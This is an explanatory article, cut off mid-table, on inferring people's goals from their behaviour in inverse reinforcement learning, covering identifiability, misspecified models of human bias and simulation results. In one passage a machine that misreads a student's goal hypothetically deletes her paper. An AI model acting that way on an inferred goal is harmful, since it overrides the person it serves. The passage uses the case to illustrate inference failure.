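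In the model of a firm whose productivity changes randomly, no number of environments could identify the full reward function. Rolland and colleagues observed the simulated firm at two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04. The condition held for a third level, 0.6, so they could predict how the firm would invest there, even though volatility was 15 times the highest level they had observed. The new environment can therefore be very different from the old ones, as long as the difference does not depend on the part of the reward function that remains unknown.

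They also show that watching someone at two discount factors is enough to predict their behaviour at any other if one of the actions can swap places with each of the others. This means that taking the two actions in either order leads to the same states with the same probabilities. Waiting in place is such an action, because Ben ends up in the same place whether he waits before or after a step. In the uncrowded streets, watching him at two discount factors would have prevented the friend's mistake at 0.85. The condition is not strictly necessary, since predictions also carried over on a grid where walls stopped the moves from swapping exactly.

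### Worst cases and particular questions

These positive results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which do not apply here because adding a fixed payment or removing options changes neither the discount factor nor the transition probabilities. Kalouptsidi and colleagues agree that predictions are generally not identified when the change affects where actions lead. Rolland and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by observing more than one environment, which rules out many of the potentials that cause it.

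The theorems also describe the worst case over all reward functions, including ones that nobody would propose. Skalse and Abate point out that some of their negative results can disappear when the observer considers fewer reward functions. For example, if the neighbour knows that Ben gets a reward for only one kind of step, no two of the remaining reward functions differ by potential shaping, and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. This argument requires that the true reward function is among those he considers and that his method never returns one outside them. A weaker version requires only that the true reward function is probably simple and that the method prefers simple ones, but then the guarantee is also only probable.

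Even a rough limit on the rewards can narrow the prediction a great deal when the change is small. Suppose the neighbour assumes that reaching the closed road is worth between −10 and 10 to Ana. When her chance of getting through falls from 90% to 89%, the average reward for setting out must be between 0.78 and 1.00, so she will go to the café on 69% to 73% of mornings. If the road were closed half the time, the same limits would allow any average from −3.9 to 4.9, and she could go on anywhere from 2% to 99% of mornings.

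## Can goals be inferred when the person's beliefs and way of choosing are unknown?

When the sky looks grey, Ana takes an umbrella 73% of the time. She counts the bother of carrying it as 1, so under the noisy-choice model she must expect it to prevent a harm of 2. She may think that rain has a 20% chance and would do her a harm of 10, or that it has a 40% chance and would do her a harm of 5. The chance times the harm is 2 in both cases, and the neighbour learns only this product from watching her.

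Nearly every result so far assumes that the observer knows what the person expects each action to do. Without that knowledge, the neighbour can't tell how to help. Suppose it rains on 20% of grey mornings. If Ana believes it's 40%, he could tell her the true figure, and she would carry the umbrella only half the time. If she already believes it's 20%, she would learn nothing from him.

He could try to tell the two explanations apart by changing what Ana believes. If the radio gives a 50% chance of rain, she should take the umbrella 98% of the time if rain would do her a harm of 10, and 82% if the harm is 5. But this works only if she trusts the radio. If she halves every forecast she hears, she will also take the umbrella 82% of the time when the harm is 10.

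### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists ran into this problem when they tried to define a person's probabilities by their choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, they act as if they were maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. (Utility here plays the part of reward.) The probabilities are unique only if each outcome is worth the same to the person whatever state the world is in. When an outcome's worth varies with the state, the person has *state-dependent utility*, and other probabilities fit equally well:

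$$p(s)\,u(s,x) = q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x)\right]$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability the person assigns to state $s$, and $u(s,x)$ is the utility of outcome $x$ in that state. If we replace $p$ with any other probabilities $q$ that are positive in the same states, and multiply each utility $u(s,x)$ by $p(s)/q(s)$, every expected utility stays the same, and so does every choice.

Betting doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Ana is equally happy with £2 for certain or a ticket that pays £10 if it rains. If a pound is worth the same to her in any weather, this implies that she thinks the probability of rain is 20%, but if a pound is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, when she might want a taxi, it implies only 11%.

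Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened, as the neighbour could by counting wet days. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If Ana believes the chance of rain is 40% when it is really 20%, an observer who assumes rational expectations will conclude that she hates rain twice as much as she does.

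### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

An observer who knows the person's goal can infer their beliefs instead. If he knew that the harm of rain to Ana was 10, he could work out from her 73% that she thought the chance of rain was 20%.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, applied this idea to professional tennis players, who choose whether to serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The researchers took the goal as known, with a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The unknown beliefs were the player's estimates of how likely each serve was to land in and, if it did, how likely he was to win the rally. They let these estimates vary with the score and the directions of the two previous first serves, but limited them to a form with 32 adjustable numbers. They looked for the beliefs that would make each player's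 serves sensible.

The players' inferred beliefs were often wrong. Nadal won 71% of his service games against Djokovic in the data. Anderson and colleagues calculated that he would have won about 92% with the best choice of serve directions, as long as Djokovic didn't notice the change and adapt. Because the players' serves were close to the best response to their inferred beliefs, the researchers concluded that the players' main problem was misjudging their own and their opponents' strengths.

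This conclusion depends on how far ahead the players plan. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Federer. If he planned each point separately, his inferred beliefs implied that he would win 81%. If he planned the whole game, they implied only 64%, which would make him very pessimistic. The whole-game model had the best statistical fit for only one of the ten pairings studied in detail. The estimates are based on who won each point as well as on the serves, and the point results pull them towards the truth.

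If we assumed that the players' beliefs were accurate, we could explain the same serves by a different goal, such as wanting to avoid serving at the body. We reject that explanation because we already know that professionals want to win, but on most mornings we don't know Ana's goal that clearly.

A mistaken belief can make a goal easier to infer if the observer knows about the mistake. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with two rewards that are risky to reach. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one is. An optimist heads for the larger one. But an observer who didn't know about the optimism might conclude that the person enjoyed danger.

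### Splitting a policy into a planner and a goal

Beliefs are only one part of how people choose. People also forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without knowing any of this in advance. They use *planner* to mean the rule that turns a person's reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias, and the observer has to infer it along with the goal.

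The observer is assumed to know the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, so he can already predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching. He must split $\pi$ into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ that together produce it, so that $p(R) = \pi$.

Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. If Ben walks to the café each morning, he may want the café, the library or anything else and have a planner that sends him to the café regardless.

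Some of the splits, called *degenerate*, are very simple. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ben does in each state and 0 to any other action. The table shows three degenerate splits below the ordinary one, along with what a friend who believed each split would do for Ben.

| How Ben chooses | What Ben wants | What a friend would do |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a good way to get what he wants | To be at the café | Drive him to the café |
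| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | To take exactly the steps he takes ($R_\pi$) | Leave him to walk |
| Takes the step with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid exactly the steps he takes ($-R_\pi$) | Stop him from walking |
| Ignores what he wants | Nothing | Anything |

The hypothesis that Ben wants exactly the steps he takes is similar to the one that Ana's rewards are the logarithm of her policy. Both explain a person's behaviour perfectly by assuming that the person wanted to behave that way.

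Watching Ben in other places can't rule out any of these splits. New environments helped earlier because the observer knew how goals turned into actions and could check which goals fitted both sets of actions. Here, each new environment only adds states to the policy, and the splits also work for the longer policy.

Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues from 2017 to show how much harm this could do. Suppose a friend follows some policy $\pi$ on Ben's behalf. His regret under a reward function is the gap between the best possible value and the value that $\pi$ achieves. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the worst policy into the best, so

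$$\text{Reg}(\pi,R) + \text{Reg}(\pi,-R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst policies, so whatever the friend does, he loses at least half of that gap under at least one of $R$ and $-R$. With a gap of 10, taking Ben to the café loses nothing if Ben likes it and 10 if he hates it. A compromise halfway between the best and worst policies loses 5 in both cases.

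### Why simplicity may not help

Results like this, known as no-free-lunch theorems, are common in machine learning. For example, any finite record of past mornings fits infinitely many predictions about tomorrow. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. It should rule out the explanation that Ben wants the world to end and walks to the café by mistake, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it does not rule out other bad explanations.

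They measure simplicity by *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program in a given programming language that outputs the thing in question. $K(\pi)$ is the description length of Ben's policy, and $K(p,R)$ is the description length of a split.

Any split that fits contains the policy, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function to produce it. So $K(\pi)$ is at most $K(p,R)$ plus a small number $c_2$. The degenerate splits are also easy to build from the policy. "Do this whatever you want" takes only a few more symbols than "do this", and so does "want exactly this". Their length is therefore at most $K(\pi)$ plus a small number $c_1$. Putting these together gives

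$$K(\text{degenerate split}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every split $(p,R)$ that fits. No explanation of Ben's behaviour can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

A similar argument applies to the true split, whatever it is. If Ben is fairly good at getting what he wants, we can reverse all his wants and suppose that he is equally good at getting the opposite of what he wants. His behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by at most the few symbols needed for two minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer a goal to its exact opposite.

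These results show that bad explanations are about as simple as any other. To show that Occam's razor would favour them, Mindermann and Armstrong also need the true split to be more complex. They state this as a conjecture and give several arguments for it. A split that we would accept has to specify how large each of a person's biases is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when the questions are asked in a different order. They argue that choosing one split therefore takes information that the policy doesn't contain. They add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years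 without success, which they regard as indicative but not a proof.

### How small are the constants?

The argument also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the description of the true split is "0" and the description of every other split is enormously long. The lengths of a split's shortest descriptions in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but there is no limit on how large that constant can be. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the degenerate splits are short. They let the reader decide how short these steps must be, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

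The size of the constant matters because simplicity priors usually halve an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit in its description. If ignoring a goal took twenty more digits to describe than pursuing it, such a prior would make pursuing it about a million times more likely, even though the two descriptions count as comparable under the theorem. For a goal and its opposite, the gap could be zero, since "choose the highest" and "choose the lowest" are equally long in most languages, and so are "likes coffee" and "hates coffee".

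Another option is to change the measure of simplicity. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* adds running time to the measure, which counts against the split with $R_\pi$ because it has to work out what Ben would do once for every action it considers. But the planner that ignores its goal takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself, so it remains among the simplest. Limiting only the planner's length doesn't help either, because the planner for $R_\pi$ is already very short, and limiting only the goal's length favours the split in which Ben wants nothing. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate splits, but it would allow others that use one of them in half of the states and another in the rest. The paper gives no reason to think a sensible split would be simpler than those.

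### Is the true split really longer?

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo published a reply arguing that Occam's razor may be sufficient to infer a person's goals. He disputed the claim that the true split of behaviour into goals and a way of choosing takes much longer to describe than the degenerate splits. Mindermann and Armstrong do not prove this part of their argument.

Their evidence about biases supports the claim only weakly. If Ana pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number, any program for her policy must reproduce this, so the degenerate splits need that information too. The shortest program for her policy might work by applying a planner to a goal. In that case, the true split would be about as short as the policy, and the degenerate splits would contain it plus a few extra symbols.

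Physics has degenerate splits as well. We can explain the paths of the planets by a law of gravity and a set of starting positions, or by no law and one long starting condition that contains their whole history. But a short program for writing out that history would have to use the law of gravity, and a physicist would find the law by reading the program. An observer could hope to find Ana's goal in the same way.

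The hope may fail because the shortest program for a person might simulate nerve cells and have no part that corresponds to a goal. Even if it had one, we might not be able to tell from the program whether the number attached to coffee measured liking or disliking. This second problem seems to be the strongest part of Mindermann and Armstrong's case, because it requires only that the true split and its reverse be about equally short, not the conjecture that the true split is longer.

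### Evidence from outside behaviour

In another appendix to their paper, Mindermann and Armstrong consider looking inside the person. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand he could have would beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. Alice may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob will very likely lose. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites, but either explains the call when combined with the matching belief.

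If we could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program, we might find a line that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. That would suggest she wants the money. If the line instead estimated the chance from Bob's behaviour and called if it was below a half, that would suggest she wants Bob. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance, and brains have no labels. In 2020 Armstrong returned to the point and argued that an observer needs to know what the parts of a mind stand for, as well as how they work.

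Neuroscientists could supply some labels by finding brain activity that occurs when people get what they want. But they would first have to know when people were getting what they wanted, which they would normally infer from what the people did or said. That inference already depends on an assumption about wanting. Still, if the link between this activity and getting what one wants were established with many people in easy cases, it could help in a hard one.

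Asking Alice what she wants has a similar drawback. Speech is behaviour, so it is part of her policy. A planner that ignores its goal can produce the words "I want the money" as easily as a call. Her answer helps only if we assume that people usually know what they want and try to say it.

Evolution seems more promising, since it might explain many biases as good choices in the conditions in which our ancestors lived. Mindermann and Armstrong object that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. Another difficulty is that natural selection acts on what animals do. If an animal wanted to starve but was so bad at it that it ate as well as its neighbours, it would leave as many young, so selection would not favour animals that wanted to eat over this one.

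### What kind of assumption is missing?

Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing ingredient a *normative assumption*, meaning a belief about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that the observer can't get from behaviour. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines. Yet people often agree about what someone wants and about when they are being irrational, so the paper concludes that people must share such assumptions. (Philosophers who study how we interpret each other's words rely on a similar one, the principle of charity.)

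The word "normative" suggests that these are value judgements, and the paper compares its result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. That comparison seems too strong, because whether Ben wants coffee looks like a fact about Ben, and whether anyone ought to bring him some is a separate question. The assumption that people mostly pursue what they want, rather than avoid it, is ordinary psychology or perhaps part of what "want" means, so someone could accept it without approving of anything Ben does.

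Other cases are harder to settle with psychology alone. Suppose Ana resolves to study but gives in and gets coffee when she smells the café. Two psychologists could agree on everything that happens in her head and still disagree about whether she wants the coffee and her resolution was idle talk, or she wants to study and the coffee was a lapse. Their disagreement is partly about which of Ana's wishes deserve respect. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a similar disagreement from 1974, when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about what was rational in a well-known choice between gambles, and that some changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other side.

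Such judgements matter more when the observer can change the person's behaviour. An advertiser who manipulates Ana into buying a coat can say that she must have wanted it, since she bought it. Her policy covers what she does both when manipulated and when left alone, so it fits his claim, but it also fits the claim that the advertisement made her act against her wishes. To distinguish a manipulative advertisement from an informative one, we need to know what she wanted, which is what we were trying to find out.

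### Learning people's biases along with their goals

If an observer can't infer goals without any assumptions, weak ones might still be enough. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. Their opening example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who uses the noisy-choice model can't tell whether she underestimated the work or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes that she cares too much about immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

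Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption is not enough to identify the person's goal, because someone who consistently acted against their own goal would also satisfy it. So they also assume either that the observer already knows the person's goal in some tasks or that the person's choices are close to optimal.

They tested both on simulated walkers in mazes of 196 squares, seven of which had a reward or a penalty. One walker always made the best choice. The other five had biases, such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating the chance of a slip. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the walkers' planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce each walker's steps.

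When some goals were known, the network first learned from 7,000 mazes whose rewards the researchers gave it, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When no goals were known, it first learned to imitate a simulated walker that always made the best choice, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 mazes. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

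| Method | Average score, all 12 walkers | Score, walker who chose best | That walker's steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the walker chooses best | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assume the noisy-choice model | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known goals | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learn both, starting from a planner that chooses best | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learn both from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
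| Exact calculation instead of a network | 72% | 98% | 26% |

The method that learned both the planner and the goal from scratch was the best at predicting what the walker would do in new mazes with the same rewards and different walls. Its planner and goal predicted well together, as Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem allows, but the goal was almost useless with a different planner. The exact calculation was the worst at predicting the walker's steps, partly because several steps were often equally good, but the goal it inferred was nearly perfect. A method's success at prediction is therefore a poor guide to whether it has found the goal.

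Learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, because the network planned imprecisely, which hurt the results more than learning the biases helped. Without noise, the exact calculation beat the network trained on known goals for all six walkers, including the biased ones. With noise, the network did better for five of the six, and the exact calculation's score fell as low as 9%.

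All of this took thousands of examples from walkers whose biases never changed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. The neighbour would need many mornings when he already knew what Ana wanted, such as when she was running for a bus. He would also need reason to think that she chooses between the café and the library the same way she runs for buses.

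## How much error in the model of the person can the inference bear?

The neighbour will never have an exact account of how Ana chooses, whether he assumes one or learns it from examples. With some kinds of error, a nearly right account still gives him a nearly right goal, but with others, a tiny mistake can reverse the goal he infers.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate study this with two behavioural models, one of how the person really chooses and one of how the observer thinks she chooses. The observer sees the policy that the first model produces and picks a reward function that would produce the same policy under the second. His model is *robust* to the error if, whatever the person's true reward function, the one he picks agrees with it on what matters to him, which may be only the best actions or the whole ordering of policies. Robustness also requires that the person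 never does anything the assumed model rules out, and that the observer would have got the right answer if his model had been true.

The definition requires Ana, whatever she wants, to act exactly as the assumed model predicts for someone whose goal agrees with hers on what matters. For example, if she is twice as noisy as the neighbour assumes, she acts like someone with the assumed noise level whose rewards are all half as large. Halving every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so this error does no harm.

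If the neighbour uses the noisy-choice model and wants the whole ranking, the noise level is the only thing he can safely get wrong. Skalse and Abate prove this both for people who plan as if they will always choose the best option later and for people who allow for their own future noise. The error can be any size and can depend on what the person wants, so the inference still works if people with more at stake are more careful. But the error has to be the same in every state, so the guarantee fails if Ana is half asleep at home and alert at the market.

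This standard is very strict. Suppose Ben's rewards for coffee, tea and juice are 2, 1 and 0. The noisy-choice model predicts that he will order them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, but he actually orders them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. From these orders, the neighbour infers rewards of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. He ranks the drinks correctly but makes the gap between coffee and tea too small. If a faulty machine gives coffee 55% of the time and juice otherwise, the neighbour will value it at 0.99 and think that Ben is better off with tea, at 1.10. In fact the machine is worth 1.1 to Ben and tea is worth 1, so the neighbour's ranking is wrong, though Ben loses only 0.1 in reward if he gets tea instead.

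### Getting only the best actions right

An observer who only needs to know the best actions can be wrong about much more. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the person plans as if she will choose best later, still identifies the best actions correctly as long as the person's most likely action in every state is the best one. (If several actions tie for best, they must also tie for most likely. The theorem requires every action to have some chance of occurring, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible methods to treat an action that never occurs as a rare one.) The other actions can occur in any proportion to one another. Suppose Ben likes juice more than tea but often points at tea by mistake, because it is next to coffee on the menu. The neighbour will wrongly rank tea above juice, but he will still know to order coffee.

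Even a small difference between behavioural models can break this condition. In an earlier example, Ben allowed for noise in his own future choices and waited in the market slightly more than half the time, although going in was better. An observer who assumed the Boltzmann-rational model would conclude that waiting was best.

The condition also fails if the observer is wrong about which options the person has. Suppose that when a café has all three drinks, Ben orders coffee 80% of the time, tea 15% and juice 5%. The café runs out of coffee on half of all mornings, and on those mornings he orders tea three times out of four and juice otherwise. Over a hundred mornings he orders coffee 40 times, tea 45 times and juice 15 times. A neighbour who sees only the receipts will infer that tea is worth 0.12 more to Ben than coffee, when it is worth 1.67 less. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman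 and colleagues, which found that this kind of mistake, called choice set misspecification, can be catastrophic.

An observer who assumes that a person always chooses the best actions must be exactly right about this, even if he wants to know only which actions are best. If there is any goal for which she would act differently, he will be wrong about the best actions for that goal, or see behaviour that his model of her cannot explain.

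### A wrong discount factor or a wrong map

All three models fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities, however small the error. The result for the discount factor holds as long as the person's actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising because reinforcement learning researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

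Suppose Ben's discount factor is 0.9 and the neighbour assumes 0.91. Potential shaping at 0.9 gives many other reward functions that fit Ben's behaviour. If a friend later plans with any other discount factor, these reward functions can lead to nearly opposite plans, so no single inferred goal can be close to all of them. If the friend plans with 0.9, they all lead to the same plans, but the neighbour's candidate reward functions differ by potential shaping at 0.91, so those can lead to nearly opposite plans.

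In either case, the STARC distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be about 0.5 or more, on a scale where 1 means opposite goals. Skalse and Abate call a distance of 0.5 very large, because the two reward functions are then nearly unrelated. The same argument works for transition probabilities if we replace potential shaping with S′-redistribution.

Outside knowledge about the rewards can make these errors much smaller. In the earlier example with anchors, the analyst knew the rewards for staying at home and staying in the market and inferred the others:

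| Assumed discount factor | Reward for setting out from home | Reward for stepping into the café |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | −0.35 | 17.9 |
| 0.91 | −0.57 | 19.9 |
| 0.95 | −2.28 | 35.9 |

An error of 0.01 in the discount factor now causes a modest error in the rewards. Even with a discount factor of 0.95, a friend who used these rewards would still send Ben straight to the café. The theorem doesn't apply because the analyst knows the anchors' rewards, and potential shaping would change at least one of them.

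Assuming that rewards do not depend on an action's outcome helps when the observer has the wrong transition probabilities, because S′-redistribution then has nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate warn that this assumption doesn't make the noisy-choice model robust by itself. The observer still gets the whole ranking right only if the person acts as she would if his transition probabilities were correct and her noise level were different. They also mention an IRL method that Viano and colleagues designed in 2021 to cope better with wrong transition probabilities.

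### Small changes in the policy

Perhaps the neighbour's model is wrong in some way he can't name, but its predictions are never off by more than about a percentage point. Skalse and Abate call one behavioural model a *perturbation* of another if the two always give nearly the same policy. They prove that an observer can tolerate all small perturbations exactly when his model never predicts similar policies for people with very different goals. This condition matters even if the model is perfect, because a policy estimated from a hundred mornings is also slightly wrong.

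No continuous behavioural model meets this condition, and both versions of the noisy-choice model are continuous. A model is continuous if small enough changes in the rewards cause only small changes in the policy. Suppose coffee is worth 0.001 more to Ben than tea. He then orders coffee 50.025% of the time, and would order it 49.975% of the time if tea were worth 0.001 more instead. These two goals are opposites, so the STARC distance between them is 1, but the neighbour would need about 16 million orders to tell with reasonable confidence which one Ben has.

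Skalse and Abate show that requiring the rewards to be reasonably large doesn't exclude such cases. Rewards of 100.001 for coffee and 100 for tea are large, but they leave Ben just as close to indifferent.

Confusing the two goals loses Ben at most 0.001 of reward per drink, so the example is less alarming than it looks. The mistake gets the maximum STARC distance only because STARC ignores the scale of rewards.

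Very strong preferences cause a more serious problem. If coffee is worth 20 to Ben, tea 10 and juice 0, he orders coffee almost every time, tea about once in 22,000 orders and juice once in several hundred million. Swapping the rewards for tea and juice barely changes his policy. But on a day without coffee, a friend who mixed the two up would get him juice instead of tea, which is worth 10 less to him. The neighbour therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit on the gaps between options before he can be sure that a small enough error in the policy means a small error in the goal.

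Hong and colleagues studied the same question in 2023 under more restrictive conditions. Skalse and Abate report that many of Hong and colleagues' results assume *strong log-concavity*, a condition Skalse and Abate call opaque. Roughly, it means that the fit to the data must get worse at some minimum rate as we move away from the best-fitting reward function in any direction. A modest error in the model of the person can then shift the best-fitting reward function only slightly.

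How much a small error matters depends on the choices. If the neighbour thinks that Ana goes to the café on 87% of mornings instead of 88%, the inferred gap falls from 1.99 to 1.90. If she really goes on 99.5% and he thinks it is 98.5%, the same one-point error lowers the gap from 5.29 to 4.18. And if he is trying to tell how much she values coffee and how much she values company, using only mornings when she gets both, shifting value from one to the other doesn't worsen the fit at all, so the condition fails.

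Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits best, which is untrue in most real cases, and for leaving open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure the error by the ordinary distance between reward functions. These objections are fair if the observer knows nothing about the rewards in advance. If he has good anchors or a short list of features, and has seen enough varied choices, a single best fit is much more plausible.

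### A temptation on the way

Psychologists usually worry about systematic errors. The standard models assume that a reward loses the same share of its value with every step of delay, but Skalse and Abate point to a large body of research suggesting that people discount *hyperbolically*. In a simple version, a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its full value. The first step of delay halves the reward's value, while the twentieth removes only about 5% of what is left. A person who prefers a larger, later reward can therefore switch to a smaller, earlier one as both get close.

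Suppose a coffee is worth 10 to Ana and a morning's study is worth 30. The main street takes her past the café door after two steps and to the library after five. A path along the river avoids the café but takes six steps to reach the library.

| Where Ana is | Coffee | Library by the main street | Library by the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 | 30/6 = 5 | 30/7 ≈ 4.3 |
| At the café door | 10 | 30/4 = 7.5 | – |

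Ana leaves home planning to take the main street to the library, but at the café door the coffee looks better, so she goes in. Her neighbour assumes that she always chooses best, with a steady discount factor of 0.9 per step. He infers that coffee now is worth at least as much to her as the library three steps later. If the coffee is worth 10, the library is then worth at most 10/0.9³ ≈ 13.7, which is less than half its true value. Nothing he sees contradicts this, because someone who fit his assumptions and had those rewards would also walk down the main street and into the café.

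Suppose Ana has the same rewards and discounting, but knows she will give in at the door. From home, the main street is worth only 3.3 to her and the river path is worth 4.3, so she takes the river path. A steady discounter who cared only about the library would take the shorter route, so the neighbour has to suppose that she enjoys the river. Even if he knows the library is worth 30, he will infer that the river walk is worth at least 30 × (0.9⁵ − 0.9⁶) ≈ 1.8. A helper who believed this might send her along the river when the café was shut and she was in a hurry.

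Assuming that Ana is less patient doesn't solve the problem. With a discount factor of 0.69, the neighbour could explain why she gives in at the door without changing the true rewards of 10 and 30. But a steady discounter makes the same choice between the coffee and the library however far away they both are. If Ana had to commit herself the evening before, say twenty steps before she left home, the coffee would be worth 10/23 ≈ 0.43 to her and the library 30/26 ≈ 1.15, so she would choose the library.

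No constant discount factor explains both choices, whatever the rewards, unless she is exactly indifferent. A neighbour who saw both choices could therefore tell that his model was wrong, provided he didn't attribute one of them to noise. If he saw only her choice at the café door, he would have no sign that the model was wrong.

### Experiments with biased people

One response is to build the bias into the model. Skalse and Abate cite Evans and colleagues (2016), who did this for an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, and Singh and colleagues (2018), who did it for attitudes to risk. But a model can still have the right bias at the wrong strength, such as a discount that falls faster or slower than Ana's.

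*Human irrationality* used simulations to test how much errors in the model of the person affect the inference. There were 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The simulated people each departed from perfect choice in one of eight ways, including noise, optimism, loss aversion, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the exact probability of each reward function under an assumed model of the person.

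The researchers scored the observer by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability he gave to the true reward function, so a lower score is better. An observer who learned nothing and gave each of the 64 reward functions an equal probability would score ln 64 ≈ 4.2. One who became confident in the wrong answer and gave the true one a probability of one in a thousand would score 6.9.

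When the observer wrongly assumed the noisy-choice model, he could do worse than if he had ignored the behaviour. His score depended far more on whether he used the wrong model than on which bias the person had. In a separate grid environment, for example, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because she couldn't see the other one. An observer who assumed noisy choice concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the one she had never considered.

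The same bias helped an observer who modelled it correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever one he had, so his driving revealed almost nothing about his goal. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, depending on how much he valued speed, and his driving removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about his goal.

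A roughly right model of the person was often enough. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength inferred the goal much better than one who assumed noisy choice. An observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another also did better than one who assumed noisy choice. This was true when the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps and the observer assumed a low discount factor, and also in the reverse case.

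This may not contradict the theorem that any error in the discount factor can ruin the inference, because the simulations posed an easier problem. The observer knew the transition probabilities and which states had rewards, and each reward had only four possible values, which ruled out the huge offsetting rewards that make the worst cases so bad. The score was also an average over many goals and environments, while Skalse and Abate require the inference to succeed for every goal. The simulations suggest there is some hope for an observer who already knows roughly what a person might want, but they don't show that assuming the right kind of bias is enough without that knowledge.

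They also don't show which biases real people have. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues as evidence that human behaviour differs observably from behaviour simulated with the standard models. *Human irrationality* explains that its experiments used simulated people because real people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered, and researchers have no independent record of what a real person wants. If researchers worked out a person's goal from her choices or answers using the wrong model of her biases, they could make the same mistake in the "true" goal as in the inferred one. The two goals would then match, and the inference would wrongly appear correct.

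## How do working methods pick one goal, and how well do they do?

Ben walks to the café every morning, and a friend who plans Ben's day wants to know why. The friend could describe every reward function that fits Ben's behaviour, but the planning software accepts only one. Any algorithm that returns a single reward function has some rule for choosing it. The rule may be explicit, such as a penalty on large rewards, or a technical detail, such as the point where a search starts.

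### The largest margin

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes two preferences that Ng and Russell proposed for choosing among reward functions. The first is for reward functions under which the observed action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, with a limit on the size of each reward. The second is for small rewards, which the algorithm implements by subtracting a penalty proportional to their total absolute size. The programmer sets the penalty's weight.

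Suppose each place on Ben's walk can have a reward between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The gaps in value between advancing and staying, at home and in the market, then add up to

$$1.71\,r_G - 0.9\,r_A - 0.81\,r_B$$

where $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_G$ are the rewards for home, market and café. Raising the café's reward from 0 to 1 adds 1.71 to the total, so the algorithm does this unless the penalty is heavier than 1.71. Lowering the reward for home to −1 adds 0.9, and lowering the market's adds 0.81.

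| Penalty per unit of reward | Home | Market | Café | What Ben seems to want |
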